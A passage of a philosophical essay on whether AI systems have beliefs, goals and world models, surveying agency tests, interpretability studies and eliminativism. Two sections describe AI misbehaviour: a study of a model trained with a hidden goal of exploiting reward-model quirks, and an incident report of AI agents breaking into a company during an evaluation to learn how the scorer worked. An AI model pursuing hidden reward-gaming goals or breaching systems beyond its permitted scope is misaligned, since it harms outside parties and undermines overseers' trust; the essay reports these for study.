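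Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly placed to stop the water, but it isn't trying to. The method also provides little evidence when few behaviours are possible, and after a single trial the mouse would be as likely to be a device as an agent. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

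Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse on ice with some cheese nearby. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that three times out of four the mouse slides in the opposite direction to its step. Stepping towards the cheese now gets the mouse the cheese 25% of the time, and stepping away gets it the cheese 75% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese will start to step away from it after enough trials to notice the change, but a mouse with a reflex to step towards the smell of cheese will keep stepping towards it.

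The result of this test can depend on what one counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat attached to it behaves as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, when a network is trained by reward, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but usually not the trained network, because its weights no longer change. Many language models are harder to classify because they can adapt within a conversation. If a user tells a programming assistant that the test command now deletes the tests, the assistant may stop using that command even though its weights stay the same.

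MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it is trying to maximise a given utility function than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming that the system is good at this, they consider agents of every level of competence. For a single decision, an agent with competence $\beta$ chooses option $d$ with a probability $\pi_\beta(d)$ proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d]}$. If there are $k$ options, the system's goal-directedness towards $U$ is

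$$\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d)-\log\tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

where the average is over what the system really does. Suppose a mouse steps towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent also does so 80% of the time, and the average log probability it gives to the mouse's steps is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2=-0.50$. Guessing gives $\ln 0.5=-0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always steps towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that always steps right scores 0.

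| Mouse | Probability that it is an agent (Orseau and colleagues) | Adapts when the ice changes (Kenton and colleagues) | Goal-directedness towards cheese (MacDermott and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps towards the cheese, but learns from what happens | 85% | yes | 0.69 |
| Steps towards the cheese by reflex | 85% | no | 0.69 |
| Always steps right | almost 0% | no | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues address the triviality problem by choosing what the utility can depend on. If it can depend on the mouse's own steps, every mouse that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, including one that always steps to the right. They therefore measure goal-directedness towards something else, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative for the same reason. Someone would have to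 choose an effect of the text, such as whether code it writes passes its tests, and could miss the model's real goal by choosing the wrong effect.

In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent in a small grid had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they made the goal area larger, the agent's measured goal-directedness towards it fell, because accidental success became easier. They also admit that a utility function can predict a system well in some circumstances and badly in others. They suggest that looking inside the system might help with both this problem and the choice of variables, though they consider the methods for doing so to be at an early stage.

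### Whether capable agents must have a world model

A system that adapts when the effects of its actions change must somehow be sensitive to those effects. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that sufficiently general agents do need one. In that paper, a world model is a set of approximate probabilities for what will happen next, given the current state and the agent's action. That is more than a representation of the current state, such as the Othello network's representation of the board.

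Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that the transition probabilities don't change, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal is a series of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between several such series. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. They don't assume that the agent has coherent preferences or that it plans.

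The idea of the proof is to give the agent a choice of two goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose the mouse is on better ice, and a step to the left takes it left 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this number asks it to step left ten times, going back to the middle each time, and to achieve either of these:

- it slides left at most $r$ times;
- it slides left more than $r$ times.

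Richens and colleagues arrange the goals so that the agent's actions show which one it has chosen. If $r$ is 7, the mouse should choose "more than 7", which has a 53% chance of success. If $r$ is 8, it should choose "at most 8", which has a 76% chance. An observer who sees a perfectly competent mouse switch goals as $r$ goes from 7 to 8 can infer that the probability of sliding left is between about 74% and 84%. With 100 steps, the range would be about one percentage point wide. By repeating this for each state and action, the observer can recover the whole world model.

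A less competent agent may switch at the wrong point, so the estimate is less precise. If $P$ is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 75% and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is off by at most 6.5 percentage points when $n$ is 101 and at most 2 when $n$ is 1,001. But an error of 2 points is large if the true probability is only 1%, so even a capable agent may have little information about rare events.

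The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals cover only the next step. A mouse with such a goal needs to know only which step is more likely to take it to the cheese. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour of this kind reveals nothing about the actual probabilities.

They also tested a version of their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions. But the average error in the recovered model was low, and it fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals.

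The result is much stronger than Savage's theorem in one respect. Savage's method can assign beliefs and desires even to a system that acts at random, and those beliefs need not be true of anything. Richens and colleagues recover the actual probabilities in the environment, so a system that ignored its environment would not satisfy their theorem. The result is also stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that any controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that a regulator that does the same thing in every state can satisfy that theorem.

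A recoverable model is not necessarily an internal representation. A mouse could store 11 answers about sliding left, one for each value of $r$ from 0 to 10, with "more than" for 0 to 7 and "at most" for the rest. The observer could work out from these answers that the probability is about 80%, but the mouse would have no state that stands for a probability, just as Block's machine has no single place that stores a fact about a bridge. Richens and colleagues describe the model as encoded in the agent's policy, which is the set of actions it would take for every goal and history. They say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what it knows.

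Since a network computes its actions from its activations, the information must be somewhere in the network. But the observer finds it by comparing what the agent would do for many different goals, so it could be spread across the weights, with no state that carries the whole model while the agent pursues any one goal. Storing separate answers becomes less practical as the number of goals grows, so a network that can achieve very many goals probably uses some of the same information for all of them. This is a good reason to look for a representation, but it isn't part of the proof.

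Researchers who look inside a neural network often change its activations and check whether it then behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues think this risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model of the world. A researcher could reply that they observe the sensible response rather than assume it.

The original theorem covers only environments that the agent can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (February 2026) argues for the same conclusion without that restriction. The term "world model" still has no settled meaning. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

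None of these results shows that an agent represents its goal, because the observer already knows the goal. Richens and colleagues compare three kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, their own method derives a world model from a goal and a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. A goal inferred by inverse reinforcement learning is still only one that fits the behaviour.

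### Targets and plans inside networks

Some of the first experiments on goals inside a network used a network that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. Researchers found 11 channels (sets of activations laid out like a map of the maze) that seemed to track the cheese's location. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes how they changed these activations to steer the mouse toward other squares. They scored how likely the mouse was to follow the path to the chosen square, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 13-by-13 mazes, changing a single channel gave an average score of 0.647, and changing all the channels gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese the researchers hadn't found.

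The network therefore contains states that carry information about a place and cause it to go there. But these states are more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for cheese. The researchers made the network go elsewhere by changing where the cheese seemed to be, without changing whatever makes it go towards cheese. A network that always has the same goal doesn't need a separate state to represent it, so the goal could be a tacit tendency in how the network uses its map, like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early.

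Researchers have found more elaborate internal states in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Players can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation of a plan that affected what the network did and predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a puzzle, the network sometimes moved in circles, which gave it more time to compute before it pushed anything. An observer who saw only its moves might have thought it had no plan yet, or that its goal was to go in circles.

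Two papers from 2025 describe these plans in more detail. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, researchers decoded what the network intended to do at each square of the board. The decoded plans sometimes contained mistakes, which the researchers suspect come from intermediate steps in which the network considers variations on its plan. They say their evidence suggests that the network searches for a solution. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reconstructs much of the mechanism that builds the plan. It also reports that giving the network extra time to compute, by showing it the opening position ten times before it moves, raises the share of puzzles it solves by 4.7%.

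This is good evidence against the view that the network merely reacts to each position. A plan represents future actions and affects what the network does because it represents them, so it is an internal representation in the strict sense. But it is closer to an intention than to a desire. Researchers can see how the network plans to get the boxes onto the targets, but that goal is the same in every puzzle and may not have an internal state of its own. Results about a small network trained on one game also do not show that a chatbot has plans of this kind.

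### A model trained to have a hidden goal

Researchers have trained some language models to have a goal that the researchers know and other people have to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One quirk was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks, even where users wouldn't want it to.

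The model also exploited quirks that it had only read about. A separate learned habit for each quirk it was trained on would not explain this. Its behaviour makes more sense if it has the general goal of doing whatever reward models score highly, and beliefs about what that is. This is close to what Kenton and colleagues look for, because the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about how its answers will be scored.

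Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send it prompts, and failed. This suggests behaviour alone can be a poor guide to a model's goal, at least when people have limited time and don't know what to look for. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success doesn't show that they found an internal state representing the goal. Marks and colleagues also trained the goal into the model deliberately, so it may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

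### What "motivated" means in an incident report

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. METR said the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answer keys.

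METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so "motivated" is based on what the agents did and wrote, not on a goal found in their activations. The evidence supports the word in the way that a mouse's steps support the claim that it wants cheese, because one goal explains the record better than another. Written reasoning is further evidence, since an agent may state its aim outright, but it is fallible. For an interpretationist, METR's statement is true if it fits the whole record well enough. A representationalist could accept the same record as evidence, but would hold that the statement is true only if the agents had internal states that represented understanding the scorer as something to achieve.

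Researchers could test the statement further without looking inside the agents. They could run similar agents in a closed simulation and tell some of them at the start exactly how the scorer works. Agents that were trying to learn this would have much less reason to attack, while agents that wanted the answer keys would have as much reason as before.

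## What follows if nothing inside matches the term

Researchers might understand a language model completely and still find nothing in it that looks like a belief. They could conclude either that the model has no beliefs or that people had been wrong about what beliefs are. Philosophers faced the same choice about humans around 1990, when small neural networks suggested that memory might not store beliefs as separate items.

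### The argument from neural networks

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause actions and other beliefs. People can gain or lose a single belief, and a belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another.
2. Some neural networks store information without having any separate states of this kind.
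3. So if human memory works like these networks, nothing in people is what common sense takes a belief to be.
4. In that case, there are no beliefs.

They did not claim that human memory works this way. They expected opponents of neural networks, such as Fodor, to welcome the argument as a reason to reject the networks.

Two examples are meant to support the first premise. In one, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. On the common-sense view, this is perfectly possible. In the other, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. The common-sense view assumes that there is a fact about whether Clouseau inferred this from his belief about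 the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

Older computer models of memory fit this picture because they give each proposition its own node. A programmer can delete "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and can check whether a search reached that node.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network, Network A, to classify 16 sentences as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". Each sentence enters the network as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property. These inputs feed four hidden units, which feed a single output unit. An output near 1 means "true". The network has 73 adjustable numbers: 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to a unit's total. After training, it correctly classified all 16 sentences and two it had never seen, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales"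 (false).

Network B was trained in the same way as Network A, on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In the older kind of model, the extra sentence would be one extra node. These two networks differed in many places, and no single difference was the added belief.

Ramsey and colleagues drew two conclusions. First, because many of the weights contribute to every verdict, it makes no sense to ask whether what the network stores about cats played a part in its verdict on dogs. Second, although both networks store the information that dogs have fur, they have nothing else in common that can be described in terms of weights and units. We ordinarily think of people who believe that dogs have fur as a real psychological group, about whom one can state general laws, but the networks that store this information don't form such a group.

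The argument applies only to networks meant as theories of the mind, not of the hardware underneath it. A document contains separate sentences even though the computer stores it as voltages. Similarly, a network that merely implemented a mind with separate beliefs would give no reason to doubt that those beliefs exist.

### How much common sense claims

Some philosophers reject the first premise. Bogdan (2015) describes common-sense psychology as a practice of gathering, using and sharing information from and about other people for biological and social purposes, rather than a rudimentary theory of the mind. He argues that it is not committed to any particular mental architecture. Interpretationists can also reject the premise. Stich himself accepted that if Dennett's more instrumentalist remarks about belief were right, no discovery about the mechanism behind people's behaviour could show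 that they have no beliefs.

These replies deal more easily with Henry than with Clouseau. People with no opinion about mental architecture would still say that Clouseau reached his conclusion from his belief about the train and not from his belief about the hotel, and would think that they could be wrong about this. Andy Clark tried to account for such judgements without separate inner states. On his account, if someone sees a car crash and dials 999, their belief about the crash caused the call because they would not have called without it. Their belief that cats have fur did not cause the call, because they would have called without that belief.

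In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replied that Clark's test gives the wrong answer for Clouseau. If Clouseau reached his conclusion from his belief about the train, but without it would have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, the test implies that the belief about the train did nothing. The objection works against a test based only on the conclusion. Removing the belief would still change how Clouseau reached it, and a researcher who can watch a network compute might be able to detect that change.

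### Separate facts in shared weights

The second premise moves from "every weight carries information about many propositions" to "the network stores no proposition separately". A much simpler network than Network A shows that this does not follow. It takes in two numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Let the input (1, 1) ask about the hotel and (1, −1) ask about the train, and let the right answers be 3 and 1. The weights must then be 2 and 1, since $2+1=3$ and $2-1=1$. Both weights contribute to both answers, so neither of them is the fact about the hotel. But one can split the pair of weights into two parts:

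$$(2,1)=1.5\,(1,1)+0.5\,(1,-1)$$

The part with 1.5 produces the whole answer about the hotel and adds nothing to the answer about the train. The part with 0.5 does the reverse. So it is clear which stored fact was active when the network replied. An engineer can also change one fact alone. For example, adding 1 to both weights changes the answer about the hotel from 3 to 5 and leaves the answer about the train at 1.

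But if the network also has to answer a third question, (1, 0), the same edit changes that answer from 2 to 3. A network storing far more facts than it has weights could not keep them all separate this way. Network A's hidden units also do more than add, so the example does not show that Network A stores its sentences separately, only that spreading information across weights does not rule this out.

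Ramsey and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still erase only that sentence. They admitted that a hidden system like this in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon also considered whether a belief might be a pattern of activations. Each sentence gives Network A's four hidden units its own pattern of values, such as 21, 75, 73 and 12 for "Dogs have fur". They objected that the pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials. If the belief is instead the network's disposition to produce the pattern, they saw no way to say that one disposition was at work on a given occasion while another was idle,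 though one can say this of the network with two weights.

Researchers have since been able to look for such a hidden system in language models. A 2022 experiment that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome relied on much the same arithmetic. The researchers treated part of one layer as a store that returns a value for each subject, and calculated a change that would alter the Eiffel Tower's value while disturbing the others as little as possible. But the edited model could not name the tower when given the city.

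Stich had described a human case that resembles this failure. Mrs T, who had a degenerative brain disease, could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but not whether assassinated people die or whether she herself was dead. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich recalls his view that common sense would no longer ascribe this belief about McKinley to her. It is similarly doubtful that editing a model's answer gives the model a belief if the new answer has few of the usual connections.

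Work from 2025 suggests that many edits are shallow. Wanli Yang and colleagues found that editing methods succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports, largely because the earlier tests had given the models part of the right answer. Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models believe implanted facts. They checked whether a model used the fact in reasoning several steps away, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether probes classified the fact like something the model already knew. Direct edits to selected weights mostly failed these tests. Training a model on many invented documents written as if the fact were true often succeeded, though not when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

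These results do not support the idea that each belief is an item in one place, because the method that targets a particular place works worst. But they also pose a problem for Ramsey and colleagues, because training on documents can change weights throughout a network and still give the model one new belief along with its consequences. The everyday claim that Henry forgot where the keys were requires no more than this, since it doesn't imply that the memory was stored in one place.

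The editing experiments are weaker evidence about the Clouseau example, because they show that a model can gain a fact but not which facts it used on a particular occasion. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence on that point, because it found the model combining separately stored facts to answer a question. These results show that a network can spread its information widely and still have states much like the ones common sense describes, though they don't show how human memory works.

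### From a false theory to no beliefs

Even if researchers had found nothing inside people that matches the term "belief", and common sense were badly wrong about what goes on there, it would not follow that there are no beliefs. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, not that planets do not exist. Rejecting a theory does sometimes mean rejecting the thing it describes, as when chemists gave up the phlogiston theory and concluded that there is no phlogiston.

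The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a similar pair of examples. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they changed their view of what light is but did not deny that it exists. Doctors who explain strange behaviour by schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome do not claim to have discovered what demons are. Ramsey and colleagues knew of no general rule for distinguishing such cases. They suggested comparing what the old and new theories posit, and accepted that the result would be a judgement call.

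A theory of reference, which explains how words attach to things, might supply a rule for terms that nothing matches. On a description theory, a theoretical term names whatever fits the theory's description. Nothing fits the chemists' description of phlogiston, so "phlogiston" names nothing. Likewise, if nothing in people fits the common-sense description of beliefs, "belief" names nothing.

On a causal-historical theory, a term names whatever people were in contact with when they introduced it, and later speakers inherit this reference. Aristotle thought the stars were made of a special element found only in the heavens and that rotating spheres carried them round the earth. Hardly any of this was true, but "star" already named the things whose light people saw at night, so his false opinions were still about stars. William Lycan expects "belief" to work the same way. He thinks the word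 refers to some information-bearing inner state that we only dimly understand, and which may have few of the properties common sense gives it. If he is right, Ramsey and colleagues' first three steps could all be correct and people would still have beliefs.

In their simplest forms, both theories go too far. If a few errors in a theory leave its terms empty, then hardly anything scientists now talk about exists, since most of their theories probably contain some errors. Lewis avoids this by letting a term refer to whatever fits closely enough. The causal theory has the opposite problem of leaving too few terms empty. When the chemist Joseph Priestley produced "dephlogisticated air", he was handling oxygen, and chemists who talked about phlogiston were in contact with oxygen all the time. The causal theory therefore seems to imply that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Ramsey, Stich and Garon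 concluded that the right theory must lie somewhere between the two.

### Stich's change of mind

A year later, Stich decided that there was no right theory of reference. Philosophers test such theories against their intuitions about examples, so he took a theory of reference to be a psychological description of how people judge what words refer to. He suggested an experiment in which people pick a central term from a theory they accept and imagine that scientists have to give up one part of the theory after another. At each step, they ask whether the term still refers to anything. Stich reported that most people who try this stop having clear intuitions once the theory is badly wrong. If so, and if common sense is as mistaken as eliminativists think, "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

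He added that even a clear answer might not matter. People's intuitions pick out one of many similar ways of connecting words to things, and he saw nothing special about that one. If "believes" refers to nothing, a slightly different relation, which he called REFERENCE*, will connect the word to plenty of people.

A later study gave Stich another reason for doubt. In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues told people a story in which the mathematician Gödel took the credit for a famous theorem that a man called Schmitt had proved. They then asked whom someone means by "Gödel" if that person has only heard that Gödel proved the theorem. Most of the Americans chose the man who took the credit, as the causal theory implies, while most of the students in Hong Kong chose Schmitt, as the description theory implies. Stich pointed out that this was only one study. But if intuitions do differ in this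 way, a theory based on them cannot show whether beliefs exist.

In *The Flight to Reference*, Stich and Michael Bishop later gave what Stich considers a simpler argument. Someone who has shown that "belief" refers to nothing must still infer that there are no beliefs. In the everyday sense of "refers", that step is trivial. But a theory of reference replaces the everyday sense with a specific relation, such as a certain kind of causal chain. One would then have to show that whenever a word stands in that relation to nothing, the things in question do not exist. Stich says nobody has any idea how to show this.

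Stich withdrew the inference from "common sense is badly wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs", though he did not conclude that beliefs exist. Frank Jackson had persuaded him that if his earlier argument worked for beliefs, it would work equally well for Venus and the big bang. Stich now thinks that questions about what exists do not depend in any interesting way on the right theory of reference. This seems sensible, since astronomers learned a great deal about Venus without one. For a language model, it suggests asking directly which of the things people say about beliefs are true of the model's states. If two researchers agreed on all of these but still disagreed about whether the states were beliefs, studying the model further would not resolve their disagreement.

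### If "belief" names a human kind

Under the causal theory, humans can have beliefs even if our theory of belief is false, but AI systems could be excluded. People learned to use "belief" for one another and for some animals. If the word names whatever kind of state those people and animals were in, a different kind of state could produce the same behaviour without being belief. Iron pyrites looks like gold but isn't gold, because "gold" names a particular metal and not everything yellow and shiny. Similarly, a language model that behaved exactly like a believer might not have beliefs.

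DeVita says that most philosophers and cognitive scientists who use words such as "believe" and "know" mean states of the mind and brain, so using the words for AI systems applies them to a categorically different architecture. He makes the same complaint about Anthropic's description of patterns in its models as "functional emotions". To know that a model has something that functions as an emotion, one would have to know which theory of human emotion is correct, and nobody does.

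The difficulty is saying which kind the word "belief" names. If it names a kind of brain state, described neuron by neuron, then octopuses and Martians have no beliefs, however they behave. This is the usual objection from multiple realisation, the idea that physically different states can be the same mental state, and it applies to people as well. Networks A and B both stored the information that dogs have fur, but had nothing else in common at the level of weights. Two people's brains probably differ at least as much. If "belief" names a kind of neural state, there may be no such kind even among humans, and the theory meant to save human beliefs would lead back to eliminativism.

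So the term has to refer to a more abstract kind, for instance a stored state that carries information, responds to evidence and guides action. Whether a language model has such states is then an empirical question, and the fact that it is made of silicon wouldn't settle it.

Multiple realisation does not guarantee that a system whose internals differ from ours can have beliefs. Whales have fins and swim, but biologists had good reasons to classify by more than shape and habitat, and so don't count them as fish. An octopus's eye evolved separately from ours but still counts as an eye, because eyes are defined roughly by what they do. Jewellers kept using the word "jade" after it was found to cover two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The causal theory doesn't settle which of these cases "belief" resembles. If psychologists found that human beliefs share some important mechanism that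 language models lack, such as a way of revising stored information after every new experience, they could treat it as essential to belief or as a detail of how humans do it. Schwitzgebel's alien is a reason to treat it as a detail, because the alien seems to find plaid dungarees hideous whatever mechanism it has inside. Human-anchored reference therefore makes it coherent to deny that a well-behaved model has beliefs, but does not by itself give a reason to deny it.

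### Explaining the behaviour away

One can also argue that a model has no beliefs by explaining its behaviour without them. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) assess two general arguments of this type. They think we should start from the attitude people would take to a pen-pal. Someone who had corresponded with a stranger for years would reasonably think the stranger had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to abandon that view simply on learning that the stranger was a machine. Sceptics therefore need to give a further reason.

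The "robustness strategy" is to point to failures. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers. Likewise, if a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes an irrelevant detail, it may never have had the ability it seemed to have.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be good evidence, but argue that a failure often has another explanation. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which makes the mistake more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also fail in predictable ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" even though they know it was Noah, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the Bible. The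 student's case is more serious because the failure is so general. The strength of such evidence depends on how much of the supposed ability breaks down and whether anything else explains the failure.

A sceptic using the etiological strategy appeals to causes, and may say that a model calls Canberra the capital of Australia only because training made those words likely. Grzankowski and colleagues find no conclusive argument here either, and say that both strategies tend to assume what they set out to prove. The causal explanation counts against saying that the model believes Canberra is the capital only if the two cannot both be true. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a similar point, that neural networks might fail to vindicate common-sense psychology without showing that it is false. Quantum physics does not vindicate the everyday view of tables and chairs, but it does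 not show that there are none.

Some explanations of behavior do give good reason to deny a mental state, though. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when he noticed small movements people made as he reached the right number. When nobody present knew the answer, Hans could not give it. Pfungst's explanation was convincing because it predicted failures that a horse who knew arithmetic would not have had. "It only predicts the next word" does not predict any particular failure, so it is a much weaker reason to deny that a model has beliefs. An explanation of why one model gives a wrong answer whenever the user's name is Alice is more like Pfungst's, because it predicts a specific failure.

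Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that ordinary practice gives people some reason to ascribe undemanding mental states to language models, though further evidence could defeat that reason. They count beliefs, desires and knowledge as undemanding, and recommend more caution about consciousness. Fodor would not accept that belief requires so little, so their position depends partly on who is right in the dispute between representationalists and their opponents.

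### Keeping, dropping or replacing the words

People who find that nothing in a model quite matches "belief" can keep the word and correct their theory of belief, as astronomers did with "star". Stich once argued that a serious science would have no use for beliefs, but he later noticed that flourishing branches of psychology seem to rely on them, such as the study of how children come to understand other people's minds. These researchers have made progress even though the word is vague.

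Researchers can also drop the term, either because it names nothing or because the category it names isn't useful to them. Weeds exist, but botanists don't use the category because it lumps together unrelated plants that gardeners dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a form of eliminativism on which some mental terms are like "weed". One form of instrumentalism does the reverse, keeping a word for practical purposes even though it names nothing. "Belief" could turn out to be like "weed" for AI systems if it covered facts stored in weights, notes in a file, and whatever a model has just accepted for the sake of the conversation. Users might then often be right when they say that a system believes something, but researchers might do better with a separate term for each of the three.

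In practice, it can be hard to tell whether someone is keeping a word or dropping it. Quine wondered whether someone who replaces talk of pain with talk of bodily states has denied that pain exists or explained what it is, and he suspected there was no real difference.

A third possibility is to replace the word. Chalmers suggests that researchers talk about an AI system's models, goals and probabilities, since these terms suggest a mind less strongly than beliefs, desires and credences do. He calls the wider category generalised propositional attitudes. It can include attitudes that ordinary language has no word for, and attitudes whose contents are not structured like sentences. A mouse with an inner map of its surroundings represents them, rightly or wrongly, even if no sentence captures what the map shows. Chalmers expects researchers to invent more precise categories as they learn more.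 For example, if they found a state that guided a model's actions but did not respond to evidence, they could name it without first deciding whether it was a belief.

DeVita wants even more neutral terms. He objects that the notion of quasi-belief is psychological in name only and could lead researchers to overlook whatever states a system really has. In his scheme, a K-state links a query to the relevant part of a system's information and then to an output. A B-state adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and a D-state ranks the possible outputs by how well they serve a goal. These labels are unlikely to make anyone think a model has human psychology. But they seem to apply equally well to a language model and to a search engine that ranks its results, so they do little to explain why it is tempting to describe language models as believers.

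New words also do not settle whether the states they name are internal representations. Chalmers's generalised attitudes are a way of describing representations, so a system that only tended to act towards some outcome might have a quasi-desire but no goal in his sense. Developers who stopped using the word "belief" would still have to decide whether a model's behaviour or its activations determine when it has lied.
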